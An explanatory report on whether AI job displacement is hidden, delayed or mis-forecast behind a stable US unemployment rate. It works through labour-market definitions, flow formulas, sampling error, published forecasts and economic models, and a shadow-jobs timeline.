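# Stable Unemployment and AI: Is Job Displacement Postponed, Hidden or Mis-forecast?

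## What the unemployment rate counts and where it stands

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do a growing share of the tasks that people do for pay, and the heads of several AI companies have forecast mass unemployment as a result. Mass unemployment has not appeared in the US unemployment rate, which is the share of the labour force (people who have a job or are actively looking for one) without a job. The rate was 4.0% in November 2026, four years after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT.

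Economists and AI researchers explain the stable unemployment rate in different ways. Displacement means losing a job, or never being offered one, because AI does the work. It may already be under way, with the people affected finding other paid work. Firms may be putting off job cuts. The losses may fall on people whom the unemployment rate leaves out. Or the forecasts may have been wrong. Each explanation puts the affected workers in a different statistical category, so the definitions matter more than usual.

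### Who counts as unemployed

The unemployment rate comes from the Current Population Survey, for which the Census Bureau interviews a sample of about 60,000 households each month. It does this for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the federal agency that publishes the results. The agency's *Employment Situation Technical Note* gives the rules for sorting everyone aged 16 and over into three groups by what they did in one week of the month, usually the week containing the 12th.

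People count as employed if, during the week, they did any paid work at all, any work in their own business, or at least 15 hours of unpaid work in a family business. People who are off sick or on holiday from a job also count as employed. People count as unemployed if they had no work that week, were available for it, and had made some specific effort to find it in the previous four weeks. Workers on layoff who expect their employer to call them back need not have searched. Everyone else is outside the labour force. Whether someone draws unemployment benefits makes no difference.

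Suppose a copywriter loses her job because her employer now uses a chatbot. If she sends out applications, she counts as unemployed. If she picks up three hours of paid freelance editing in the survey week, she counts as employed. If she enrols on a nursing course and stops looking for work, she leaves the labour force. AI has displaced her in all three cases, but only the first adds to the unemployment rate.

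U-6, the broadest rate in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Alternative measures of labor underutilization*, includes some of the people the unemployment rate leaves out. It adds people who want a job and have looked in the past year but not in the past four weeks (the "marginally attached"), and people who work part time because they cannot get full-time hours. In November 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), 6.9 million people were unemployed, 1.5 million were marginally attached, and 4.5 million were working part time because they could not get full-time hours. Together, the three groups equalled about 7.5% of the labour force plus the marginally attached. U-6 still leaves out about 4 million of the 5.5 million people outside the labour force who said they wanted a job.

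The participation rate is the labour force as a share of the adult population. It falls when people stop looking for work, but also when they retire or go to college, so by itself it is a poor measure of displacement. The rate was 61.8% in November, down from 62.5% a year earlier, but most of that drop comes from a change in method. The Bureau of Labor Statistics introduced new population estimates in January 2026 without revising the older figures, which alone lowered the rate by 0.4 point, as its *Why a +0.1 percentage point over-the-month difference…* explains.

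For many purposes, the prime-age employment rate, the share of all people aged 25 to 54 who have a job, is a better check than the unemployment rate. It does not depend on whether people without jobs are looking for work, and the age limits exclude most students and pensioners. A displaced 40-year-old who stops looking is no longer counted in the unemployment rate but still lowers the prime-age employment rate. Its weakness for studying AI displacement is that it excludes people under 25, many of whom are looking for their first job.

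### The flows behind the rate

A steady rate is compatible with a great deal of movement. Every month some workers lose or leave jobs and start looking, while some of the people already looking find work. Call the share of employed people who become unemployed in a month s, the separation rate, and the share of unemployed people who find work in a month f, the job-finding rate. With E people employed and U unemployed, sE people enter unemployment each month and fU people leave it. Unemployment holds steady when the two flows match:

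sE = fU

Dividing both sides by the labour force, E + U, turns U into the unemployment rate u and E into 1 − u. So s(1 − u) = fu, and therefore

u = s / (s + f)

If s = 1.3% and f = 30%, the formula gives 0.013 / 0.313, or about 4.2%. In a labour force of 170.5 million, roughly 2.1 million people would then enter unemployment every month and as many would leave it.

The survey's recent numbers are close to this example. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Statistical summary table* for October 2026 shows 7.07 million unemployed, of whom 2.17 million had been out of work for less than five weeks. The remaining 4.9 million must have carried over from September, when there were 7.11 million, so about 31% of September's unemployed had left unemployment a month later. The newcomers amounted to 1.3% of September's employment. These figures are rough because the formula leaves out people entering or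 leaving the labour force. Some of those who left unemployment had stopped looking without finding a job, and many newcomers had not lost one. Of October's unemployed, 3.1 million were entering or re-entering the labour force, almost as many as the 3.2 million who had lost a job or finished a temporary one.

It is still useful because it shows how fast displacement would show up in the unemployment rate. When s or f changes, the actual rate closes a fraction s + f of the gap to its new steady level each month, which is nearly a third in the example. If AI layoffs doubled s to 2.6%, the steady rate would be 8%, and the actual rate would reach about 6.8% within three months. Any long delay would therefore have to come from whatever is keeping s low or f high in the meantime.

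The formula also shows how the unemployment rate can stay the same while the labour market weakens. If s falls to 1.1% and f to 25%, workers lose their jobs less often and the unemployed take longer to find new ones, but the rate is still 4.2%. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has said AI could push unemployment to 20%. At that level, s must be a quarter of f. This would take a separation rate of 7.5% a month, almost six times the one in the example, if f were 30%, or a job-finding rate of about 5% if s stayed at 1.3%.

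### How much job loss one month can hide

The unemployment rate is estimated from a sample, so small changes in it may be due to chance. When unemployment is near 6%, the Bureau of Labor Statistics puts the margin of error on the monthly change at about 0.3 percentage point either way, or 425,000 people, with 90% confidence. Unemployment is now lower, which makes the margin a little narrower. In October 2026, a one-month change had to reach 0.21 point, or 369,000 unemployed people, for the Bureau to call it statistically significant. The threshold for a change in the number of employed people was 683,000.

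Unemployment could therefore rise by about 370,000 people in a single month without the survey reliably detecting it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found only two statistically significant monthly changes between January 2024 and March 2026, in February and July 2024.

Slow losses are easier to detect than these figures suggest, because they add up while the margin of error hardly grows. Over twelve months the threshold was 0.28 point, or 476,000 people, in the November 2025 edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Statistical summary table*. A net 40,000 people a month moving into unemployment could stay within the margin of error for about a year. At 100,000 a month, the total would pass the six-month threshold of 460,000 in less than six months. Because these are net figures, growth elsewhere in the economy could also hide displacement on that scale by offsetting it, regardless of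 sampling error.

Weekly claims for unemployment benefits provide a second check, and they have no sampling error because they count applications. An extra 369,000 layoffs in a month would mean about 85,000 more potential claimants a week. Even if only half of them filed, the weekly total would rise from its recent average of 194,000 to above 230,000, a level that no week of 2026 had exceeded by the end of November. A sudden wave of layoffs would therefore probably show up in at least one of the two sources. Claims do not capture jobs that employers never offer, because nobody files a claim for those.

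### The figures for November 2026

The table sets the latest figures beside those for November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release.

| Measure | November 2022 | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 3.6% | 4.0% (November 2026) |
| U-6 | 6.4% before seasonal adjustment, about 6.7% after | about 7.5% (November 2026, from its parts) |
| Prime-age employment rate | just under 80% | 80.7% (November 2026) |
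| Hires in the month, as a share of employment | about 4% | 3.4% (October 2026) |
| Layoffs and discharges in the month, as a share of employment | about 1% | 1% (October 2026) |
| Weekly benefit claims, four-week average | in a range of roughly 200,000 to 240,000 | 194,000 (late November 2026) |

Unemployment is somewhat higher than when ChatGPT appeared. The rate climbed from 3.6% to 4.5% by November 2025 and has since fallen by half a percentage point, well beyond the margin of error. U-6 has risen by slightly less than a percentage point over the four years, based on the unadjusted 2022 figure in YCharts' *US U-6 Unemployment Rate*. Berger's *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* (2026) puts prime-age employment at 80.70%, slightly above its 2022 level, though the new population estimates mean the two figures are not quite comparable. Workers in the middle of their careers have not left employment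 in large numbers.

Layoffs are even scarcer. New claims for unemployment benefits fell to 181,000 in the last week of November, the fewest since May 1969, when the labour force was less than half its present size. In ABC News' *US unemployment claims tumble to 181,000, lowest since 1969* (2026), Thomas Simons, an economist at the financial firm Jefferies, warns that seasonal adjustment around Thanksgiving makes that week's figure hard to trust. The four-week average is more reliable, and it is also low. *Jobless claims fall to multidecade low* (Brown, 2026) charts this average since January 2022, a period in which it peaked at 250,750 in June 2023 and mostly stayed above 200,000.

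Hiring is the weak part of the labor market. Employers hired 5.365 million people in October, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Openings Hit 7.739 Million Ahead of Fed Meeting* (2026). That is 3.4% of employment, down from about 4% four years earlier. The hires and layoff rates come from a survey of employers and differ from f and s in the formula, because hires include people who move straight from one job to another and layoffs exclude people who quit. But the rates are consistent with the low-s, low-f example.

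Commentators read the November report in opposite ways. Payrolls shrank by 6,000 when forecasters had expected a gain of around 90,000, yet the unemployment rate fell. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, argued that it fell for the wrong reason, because the labour force had shrunk by 178,000. Rainey also quotes Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics, who saw an economy at or near full employment with few idle people left to hire. The sampling error is too large to rely on either reading. October's threshold for a significant monthly change in the labour force was 673,000, nearly four times the reported fall, and the margin on monthly payroll growth is 122,000 either way. Berger treats the payroll figure as ordinary noise around slow job growth. Slow growth is enough to hold unemployment steady while the labour force is also growing slowly.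 That seems right, and the trend over the year is a better guide than a single month.

Unemployment has not followed a common pattern across countries. In the three years after ChatGPT's release, the US rate rose by almost a percentage point, Britain's rose from just under 4% to about 5%, and the euro area's fell from about 6.7% to a little over 6%. The definitions are similar enough to compare directions, although low response rates have made the British survey less reliable. Much the same AI products were on sale in all three places, so AI alone cannot easily explain why unemployment rose in some and fell in another. Britain, for example, also raised payroll taxes on employers in 2025.

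AI systems became far more capable over these four years and spread quickly through American workplaces. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), cites a household survey in which more than 40% of employed people said they used AI at work. The brief nonetheless found little evidence of significant job losses from AI. Employers are keeping their staff but hiring slowly, which economists call a "low-hire, low-fire" market. AI could produce this pattern if firms use software for work they would otherwise hire people to do. So could high interest rates and unpredictable trade policy, which ABC News blames for the weak job growth of 2025.

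Total employment and vacancies are weak evidence of whether AI is displacing workers, even in finance, where much of the work is desk work that AI does well. In November, employment in financial activities was 129,000 below its May 2025 peak. But Irwin (2026) reported in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* that finance and insurance firms had 162,000 more vacancies in October than the month before.

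## The forecasts of mass unemployment

The best-known forecast of mass unemployment is Dario Amodei's. In an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, published on 28 May 2025, he said AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026, just after the first year ended, and 4.0% in November, but the forecast period runs until May 2030.

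For unemployment to reach 10% by the deadline, the number of unemployed people would have to rise by about 10 million, or about 240,000 a month from December 2026. A rise that steep would be distinguishable from sampling error within two or three months. If the rise didn't start until January 2029, it would have to be about 600,000 a month, well above the pace of the 2008–09 recession.

The job losses Amodei forecasts may be too small to produce the unemployment he forecasts. Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), an essay by an investment research firm, puts white-collar workers at half of US employment, or about 82 million people. If a fifth of them are in entry-level jobs, losing half of those jobs would raise unemployment to about 9%, even if nobody affected found other work. For unemployment to reach 20%, 27 million more people than now would have to be unemployed,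 equal to a third of all white-collar workers. Unemployment would therefore reach the upper end of Amodei's range only if AI also displaced experienced staff or the first losses caused a recession.

Axios also reports that Amodei and others expect companies first to stop opening new positions, then to stop replacing people who leave, and finally to replace existing staff with AI. The first two steps would produce a low-hire, low-fire market like the present one, though the present market could have other causes. Amodei attached no probability to any of this, so if mass unemployment has not happened by May 2030, that would not show he was wrong to say it could.

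### Why new jobs might not follow

Earlier technologies also destroyed whole categories of work. Farming went from 30–40% of American jobs to 2–5%, as Lichtenberg (2026) recalls in *‘Ghost GDP,’ a white-collar recession, and the death of friction*, and labour moved into other work. Forecasters of mass unemployment argue that AI blocks the usual routes from lost jobs to new ones.

One way displaced workers find new work is to move to a similar job in another industry. A paralegal whose work disappears might normally become an insurance claims handler, but AI is getting better at both jobs. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" that would displace the least skilled workers first and then more skilled ones (reported in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*). In a policy framework published in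 June, Anthropic made a similar claim, conditional on AI capabilities continuing to advance.

Retraining takes time, so rapid AI progress could make it risky. Amodei told Axios that companies would shift from using AI to help workers towards using it to do the job itself, perhaps in "a couple of years or less". Someone who spends two years training for a new office occupation may find that AI can do that work too by the time they finish.

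The remaining way to avoid mass unemployment is for displaced workers to move into new kinds of work, and the forecasters' argument is strongest against this possibility. Citrini Research points out that every job earlier technologies created needed a human to do it. If AI can also do the new jobs, including managing AI, programmers who lose their jobs cannot all move into them. Faster retraining or a slower rollout would not solve this problem.

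Even so, unemployment would not have to rise, because displaced office workers could compete for the many jobs that are physical or require a human to be present. Wages in those jobs would fall, perhaps a long way. Amodei allowed for this when he warned in the January essay of a lasting underclass of unemployed *or* very-low-wage workers. A forecast of 10–20% unemployment needs a further assumption, such as that displacement happens too fast for people to find new jobs, that wages cannot fall far enough, or that spending collapses.

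### The Citrini scenario

Citrini Research published an essay on 22 February 2026 that describes a collapse in spending. It takes the form of a memo written in June 2028, when unemployment is 10.2% and the S&P 500 share index has lost 38% of its value. The firm called it "a scenario, not a prediction", but investors took it seriously, and Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) partly blamed it for that week's dip in the market.

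In the scenario, companies lay off white-collar staff and spend some of the savings on AI. Those workers spend less, so other companies lose sales and protect their profits by buying more AI and laying off more people. The essay calls this a loop with "no natural brake".

The essay's example shows where the loop could break. A company that spent $100 million on staff and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on staff and $20 million on AI. Of the $30 million that staff lose, $15 million goes to AI suppliers and $15 million to shareholders as higher profits or to customers as lower prices. Total spending collapses only if these recipients spend much less of the money than the dismissed workers would have. That could happen for a while, since wealthy people save more, but the essay does not show that it would last. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a rebuttal within days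 that, according to Fortune (2026), relied on current economic data.

The scenario gives dated milestones that can be checked against real data. In it, vacancies fall before unemployment rises, because many displaced workers take worse jobs. The essay's example is a product manager on $180,000 who ends up driving for Uber for $45,000. Vacancies drop below 5.5 million in October 2026, with about 1.7 unemployed people for each one. The real figure for that month was 7.74 million, with 0.9 unemployed people per vacancy. Stable unemployment in late 2026 is therefore consistent with the scenario, but the number of vacancies is not. The next milestones are a recession by the second quarter of 2027 and 487,000 new benefit claims in a week in the third quarter, about two and a half times the recent average.

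### A model in which AI learns from workers

In *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Unemployment*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, Wang and Wong (2025) obtain an even higher unemployment rate without any collapse in spending. They start from the standard model behind the formula u = s / (s + f) and add an AI that learns from its users.

Everyone in the model either has a job or is looking for one. Call the share with a job H and the capability of AI A. Capability grows at the rate

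μH − δ

where μ is the speed at which AI learns from employed people and δ is the rate at which errors wear its capability away. More capable AI makes workers more productive. It also gives firms more frequent chances to replace them, at a rate of ρμA per job, where ρ measures how exposed jobs are to AI.

When such a chance comes up, the firm and the worker renegotiate the wage. The firm compares the value of running the AI alone with the joint surplus, which is what the firm and worker together gain by continuing the job. If the AI is worth more, no wage would satisfy both sides, and the firm replaces the worker. If it is worth less, the worker stays but accepts lower pay, because the firm now has an alternative.

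When firms do choose replacement, employment changes according to

dH/dt = α(1 − H) − σH − ρμAH

Here α is the rate at which people find jobs, and σ is the rate at which they lose them for ordinary reasons. These are like f and s but measured per year. The last term is displacement by AI.

The economy can settle into three steady states. In the no-AI state, AI learns too slowly to make up for its errors and its capability fades away, so employment returns to the ordinary level, α / (α + σ). In the unbounded-AI state, firms never find replacement worthwhile. AI keeps improving, and employment stays at the ordinary level or slightly higher. In the some-AI state, firms replace workers until so few are left that learning only just offsets errors. Capability then stops growing, which means μH = δ, and therefore

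H = δ / μ

Wang and Wong estimate δ at 0.462 and μ at 0.632. With these values, 73% of workers end up employed, compared with 95% before AI, which is the paper's 23% employment loss. About half of that loss, 11.5 percentage points, comes in the first five years and would raise unemployment from 5% to 16.5%, well within Amodei's range.

Most of this would happen almost at once. At the calibrated starting values, α is 3.942, σ is 0.207 and ρμA is about 0.44, so employment would fall to 3.942 / (3.942 + 0.207 + 0.44), or 86%, within about a year. Nothing like that has happened since ChatGPT's release. In the model, job-finding also rises because firms compete for more productive workers, and the increase in unemployment comes entirely from extra job losses. The actual labour market shows the opposite on both counts. Either most firms do not yet have the option to replace workers, as the model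 assumes they do, or the calibration is wrong.

The calibration is doubtful because the long-run result depends only on δ and μ, and Wang and Wong had no direct measurement of either. For μ they took a typical "learning rate" from machine learning, which sets how much a neural network changes at each training step. They applied it once per working hour and assumed that 30% of workers use AI, the middle of a survey range of 20–40%. At 20%, AI would never take off and nobody would lose a job to it, while at 40%, long-run unemployment would be 45%. For δ they used Moore's law, treating its 18-month doubling period as the time in which AI loses half its capability, though a 4% monthly error rate gives a similar value.

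Another key assumption is that replacing a worker costs only 0.43% of output, a figure Wang and Wong derived from business spending on AI as a share of sales. At higher costs, or if firms have more bargaining power, the unbounded-AI state also becomes possible, and they note that current data could not show which of the two states the economy is heading for. The paper shows that lasting mass unemployment is possible in a fairly standard economic model, but its 23% figure is an illustration and deserves little weight as a forecast.

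### What economists and forecasters expect

Most economists expect much smaller effects, even from very capable AI. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts and 38 "superforecasters" (people with outstanding forecasting records) between October 2025 and February 2026. One scenario described rapid progress by 2030, with AI that surpasses all freelance software engineers, paralegals, customer service agents and clerical workers. The economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average. Their median forecast for unemployment in that scenario was about 6% in both 2030 and 2050.

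The economists did expect people to leave the labour force. In the rapid scenario, their median forecast was that participation would fall from about 62% to 59% by 2030 and 55% by 2050. With slow AI progress, the median forecast for 2050 was 59%, and Karger and colleagues attribute the difference, around 10 million people, to AI. The economists were also very unsure. Their combined forecasts implied roughly a one-in-seven chance that participation would fall below 45% by 2050 in the rapid scenario.

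Karger and colleagues found that the experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive. Faster AI progress alone will therefore not settle the argument, because someone who expects 6% unemployment even when AI far outperforms human paralegals will not change that forecast just because such AI arrives early.

The most relevant survey on timing is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published on 2 June 2026. It asked when most of its panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. It defined AGI as a commercial AI system that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert and the median superforecaster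 both put the chance of this happening before 2100 at 80%. Assuming it does, the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047, and the experts saw only a 25% chance of it happening by 2039.

These dates are far beyond Amodei's deadline, but they do not directly contradict him, because unemployment could reach 10% long before AI outperforms top professionals in every office occupation. The panel may also be too cautious about AI progress. It expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person about three and a half hours. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

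### How Anthropic's position has shifted

Amodei has changed his emphasis several times. Lichtenberg reports that in May 2026 Amodei appealed to the Jevons paradox, the observation that total use of a resource sometimes rises when it becomes cheaper to use. He argued that if AI does 90% of a job, people spend all their time on the other 10% and become about ten times as productive.

Whether this saves jobs depends on demand. If each worker produces ten times as much, employment holds up only if customers buy ten times as much. If the price falls to a tenth, sales rise tenfold when demand has an elasticity of 1, meaning that purchases grow in proportion as the price falls. With an elasticity of 0.5, sales only triple, and about two-thirds of the jobs disappear. If AI later takes over the remaining 10% of the work, extra demand will not save any jobs.

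In June Amodei repeated his warning, writing that large and lasting job losses might be intrinsic to the technology. He proposed wage insurance and, if demand for human labour fell permanently, a basic income. *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪：AI可能会造成大规模、长期性的岗位流失* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, relays a report that AI executives had been stressing shared benefits over disruption because their companies were preparing to go public. Critics had earlier dismissed his warnings as hype. Commercial motives can explain either message, so they are a poor guide to which is right.

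Anthropic's own economists have found little sign of displacement so far. In March 2026 Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, the company's head of economics, published an index meant to give early warning of job losses. Axios' *Anthropic launches AI job destruction detector* (2026) reported that the index showed "limited evidence" of an effect on unemployment. In July McCrory wrote that he and his colleagues "don’t see significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market". He did not expect AI to have noticeably raised unemployment a year later, because its abilities are uneven. He found no occupation on the Labor Department's list in which people use Anthropic's AI, Claude, for every task, and complex work still needs someone to direct the AI and catch its mistakes.

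McCrory's forecast runs only to July 2027, almost three years short of Amodei's deadline, so Lichtenberg's headline goes too far in saying that McCrory explained why Amodei was wrong. McCrory's evidence does count against the fast version of Amodei's forecast, in which AI would already be replacing large numbers of office workers. 凤凰网's *Anthropic：AI没有导致失业率的增加* (2026) lists two signs to watch for in the 12 months to July 2027: unemployment in highly exposed jobs rising relative to unemployment elsewhere, and human expertise becoming less valuable when people work with AI agents.

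Anthropic still treats mass unemployment as a serious possibility. According to Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions*, the company's policy proposals start with wage insurance now and reserve basic-income-style payments for unprecedented unemployment. In September Anthropic released *What will our economic future look like?*, an economic model that shows users what economy would follow from their own predictions about AI capabilities. Its published scenarios include 15% economic growth alongside mass unemployment by 2030, according to Euronews' *Anthropic says AI could bring both 15% growth and mass unemployment* (2026), and the loss of one in five white-collar jobs in four years, according to Jassem's *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs in four years* (2026).

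## The argument that shadow jobs absorb displaced workers at first

One explanation for the calm labour market is that displaced workers are finding other jobs for now but will later stop finding them, so mass unemployment could still be coming. Some writers on AI use the term "shadow jobs" for useful work that goes undone because workers are too scarce or too expensive. As AI takes over existing jobs, the people who held them move into shadow jobs, and the unemployment rate hardly changes. But AI keeps improving, and in time it can do the shadow jobs too. Newly displaced workers then have no shadow jobs to move into, and those who moved earlier lose their jobs again, so unemployment rises late and fast.

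The idea that workers are scarce has good support. Autor (2024), a labour economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote that rich countries "will run out of workers before we run out of jobs" unless immigration policy changes massively. Birth rates have fallen, and everyone who will turn 30 in 2053 is already alive. Autor made this argument to reassure people who fear that AI will leave fewer jobs. People who expect mass unemployment can also accept it, because a shortage of workers would explain why displacement doesn't visibly raise unemployment at first, but not how long that will last.

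A shadow job is one that an employer would fill only if labour cost less. Nobody advertises it, unlike a vacancy, which the employer wants to fill at the pay on offer. A care home might want a third aide on each shift if aides cost $17 an hour, but at $20 it makes do with two. Karnofsky, in *“Technological unemployment” AI vs. “most important century” AI*, gives examples of work that could absorb people displaced by automation, including care work in which people want human company, intricate work with the hands, interviewing neighbours to collect local data, and labour on small, picturesque farms.

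### How a shadow job becomes a real one

Every job that someone could usefully do can be ranked by how much it is worth to an employer. Employers fill jobs from the top of the ranking and stop where a job is worth no more than a worker costs. If workers cost $20 an hour, a job worth $21 an hour exists but one worth $19 does not. The reserve consists of jobs that, like the $19 one, are worth slightly less than a worker costs.

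If the wage is $20, a job worth $19 comes into being when the wage falls to $19 or when customers have more money to spend and bid the job's value up to $20. AI could cause both changes at once, because displaced workers compete for jobs and push wages down, while cheaper goods leave customers with money to spend on other things.

The size of the wage fall depends on the elasticity of labour demand, which is the percentage by which the number of jobs grows when wages fall by 1%. The required fall is

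wage fall = (jobs lost − jobs replaced by higher spending) / elasticity

Suppose AI eliminates 5% of jobs and the elasticity is 0.5. If spending does not change, wages must fall by 5 / 0.5, or 10%, before everyone has work again. If higher spending replaces four of the five percentage points of lost jobs, wages only have to fall by 2%. The elasticity of 0.5 is an illustration, and at 0.25 both wage falls would be twice as large.

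How much workers lose during the transition therefore depends heavily on how the gains from AI are spent. Berger, in *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, complains that people who predict both very rapid growth and mass unemployment rarely explain what the new productive capacity would be used for. If its owners spend the proceeds on restaurants, nursing and house repairs, they create far more jobs than they would by spending on more computing power once the data centres are running.

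The essay *If it can be done by AI, it probably will be* describes a toy model whose results depend mostly on spending. In one scenario, AI accounts for about a seventh of labour hours in 2030, and pay for the simplest tasks has risen because there is more work to do and there are more openings per person. AI cannot yet do the more demanding work, and there are too few people to do all of it.

A government could also pay part of the wage. In *Betting on Humans*, Leicht and Ball (2026) propose a tax subsidy for junior employment, so that firms keep a reason to find uses for junior staff. In the example above, a subsidy of $1 an hour would create the $19 job without cutting the worker's pay.

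Nobody has to plan this, since employers can make money from it. *Finally we have created the silver bullet*, a blog post attacking forecasts of mass unemployment, points out that if 30% of the workforce wanted work and could not find it, somebody could get rich by employing them. That is a good reason to expect absorption in general, but it holds only while people can produce something worth more than the lowest pay they would accept and AI cannot produce the same thing for less.

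### An illustrative timeline

A small model shows how a flat unemployment rate could turn into a steep rise. Suppose the reserve of shadow jobs equals 10% of the workforce, or about 17 million jobs in the United States, and AI displaces 2% of the workforce, or about 3.4 million people, from ordinary jobs each year. Each year AI also becomes able to do another 15% of the original reserve, equal to 1.5% of the workforce, and takes over those jobs whether or not anyone has moved into them. Nobody has measured any of these quantities, so the dates that follow are only examples.

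After t years, AI has displaced 2t points of the workforce, and 10 − 1.5t points of shadow jobs are left for people. There is room for everyone as long as

2t ≤ 10 − 1.5t

This holds until t = 10 / 3.5, or about 2.9 years. Unemployment then rises 3.5 points a year, with 2 points from people losing ordinary jobs and 1.5 points from people losing the shadow jobs they had moved into. The table starts from an unemployment rate of 4%.

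| Years from the start | Displaced from ordinary jobs so far | Shadow jobs left for people | Unemployment rate | Unemployment rate if AI never learns the shadow jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 8.5% | 4% | 4% |
| 2 | 4% | 7% | 4% | 4% |
| 3 | 6% | 5.5% | 4.5% | 4% |
| 4 | 8% | 4% | 8% | 4% |
| 5 | 10% | 2.5% | 11.5% | 4% |
| 6 | 12% | 1% | 15% | 6% |

If AI never learns to do the shadow jobs, the flat period lasts five years and unemployment then rises by 2 points a year. Either way, the unemployment rate in the second year would show no sign of displacement, even though AI had already displaced one worker in 25.

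Once the rise began, it would be hard to miss. At 3.5 percentage points a year, unemployment would grow by about 500,000 people a month, well above the survey's threshold for a significant one-month change. The rise would be slightly slower than in the worst twelve months of the 2008–09 recession.

The size of the reserve affects the date less than one might expect. Suppose displacement starts at half a point in the first year and doubles every year after that, as it might if AI spread quickly. The same reserve then lasts about 3.4 years, and one twice as large lasts only about eight months longer, because most of the displacement comes at the end.

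A more general argument also suggests that job losses would come with little warning. Hosseini and a co-author argue in *Five misunderstandings about AI's labor impacts* that automating half of all tasks, or even 99% of them, need not reduce employment, because people can specialise in what remains. Today's employment level is therefore a poor guide to where employment will end up. They wrote this to correct pessimists, but it also means that stable employment is weak evidence against pessimism.

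The sharp turn in the table depends on the model's simplifying assumption that there is a single reserve of jobs, open to everyone until all are filled. In practice, a displaced translator and a displaced accountant have different alternatives, which would run out at different times. Berger expects "a very long sequence of irregularly staggered occasionally-rapid transitions" lasting years and probably decades. If the reserves run out one by one, total unemployment would rise gradually, so a late rise is easier to defend than a sudden one.

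### What absorption does to the unemployment rate

In the timeline, displaced workers move into shadow jobs instantly, but many actually spend some time unemployed first. The formula u = s / (s + f) shows how much that time affects the unemployment rate.

Suppose AI raises the separation rate s from 1.3% to 1.4% a month. About 160,000 more people then become unemployed each month, or nearly 2 million more a year. If the job-finding rate f stays at 30%, unemployment settles at 0.014 / 0.314, or about 4.5%, compared with 4.2% before. If f falls to 20%, it settles at 0.014 / 0.214, or about 6.5%.

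Most of the difference comes from slower job-finding. With f at 20%, unemployment would be 6.1% even without the extra separations. Two million displaced workers a year barely raise the unemployment rate as long as people find new jobs at the usual speed.

For unemployment to reach 6.5%, job-finding has to slow down for everyone. If displaced workers alone took twice as long as other people to find work, unemployment would be about 4.8%. Even if they took a year on average, it would be only 5.2%. A few hundred thousand former copywriters and programmers could struggle to find work without raising the national rate much.

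At the timeline's faster pace, 2% of the workforce would be displaced each year. If all of those workers passed through unemployment and found new jobs at the usual speed, the unemployment rate would rise by about half a percentage point and then stay there. Even with successful absorption, a "flat" rate would therefore include a small early rise, unless most displaced workers moved straight from one job to the next.

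### Disguised unemployment

Absorption can keep the unemployment rate low while displaced people do badly. The economist Joan Robinson described this in her 1936 article "Disguised Unemployment". She argued that where there is no proper system of unemployment benefits, people who lose their jobs have to scrape a living from work that is much less productive. One of her examples was selling matchboxes in the Strand in London. A survey would count a match seller as employed, but he would return to his old trade at once if there were a job for him.

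Robinson was writing about slumps, which are caused by a lack of spending and in which the economy loses the output of the old job. Displacement by AI would be even better disguised. Suppose an analyst loses her job to AI and takes one that pays half as much. AI still produces the analysis and she now produces something else, so total output rises. She is still employed and the economy has grown, so the loss appears only in her pay.

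This may be the most plausible way for stable unemployment to be misleading, since it does not require any reserve to run out. *Why I'm worried about job loss* argues that a labour market can keep people employed and still become worse for them, as wages come under pressure, entry-level routes into careers collapse and the owners of capital take more of the gains. The essay is less concerned with whether jobs exist than with how many there are, what they pay and how much bargaining power workers have.

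Jobs could also get worse without anyone changing employer. *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) models a firm that cannot write effort into a contract and cannot fine its workers, so it has to reward excellent work. AI makes all work easier, but it reduces the effort needed for satisfactory work by more than the effort needed for excellent work. If excellent work used to take 10 units of effort and satisfactory work 5, and with AI they take 8 and 1, the extra effort that the firm has to reward rises from 5 units to 7.

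At some point the firm stops seeking excellent work and replaces a demanding, well-paid job with an undemanding, badly paid one. Fahn and colleagues find that this can happen even when the demanding job creates more combined value for the firm and the worker. The result is theoretical and does not show how common such replacements are, but they would leave the unemployment rate unchanged.

### If pay does not fall or skills do not transfer

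Employers are usually reluctant to cut pay, but absorbing displaced workers through lower wages would require large cuts on this timeline. With an elasticity of 0.5, a reserve of 10% consists of the jobs that become worth filling as pay falls by up to 20%. Pay would have to be about 5% lower after one year, 11% after two, and 20% by the time the reserve runs out, assuming that shadow jobs are spread evenly over that range, that AI takes them evenly, and that spending does not rise.

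These falls are relative to the value of what workers produce. If that value grows by 4% a year in dollars, half from inflation and half from productivity, a pay freeze is a relative cut of about 4%. Employers could therefore make most of the first year's adjustment without cutting anyone's pay in dollars, but they would have to make such cuts in the second year.

If employers freeze pay but never cut it, the flat period disappears. Unemployment reaches about 4.3% after one year, 5.2% after two and 6.7% after three, because pay does not fall fast enough to create shadow jobs. Unemployment can therefore stay flat for a long time and then rise suddenly only if wages are flexible or spending on human work increases a lot. With sticky wages and little extra spending, it would start rising sooner and climb slowly.

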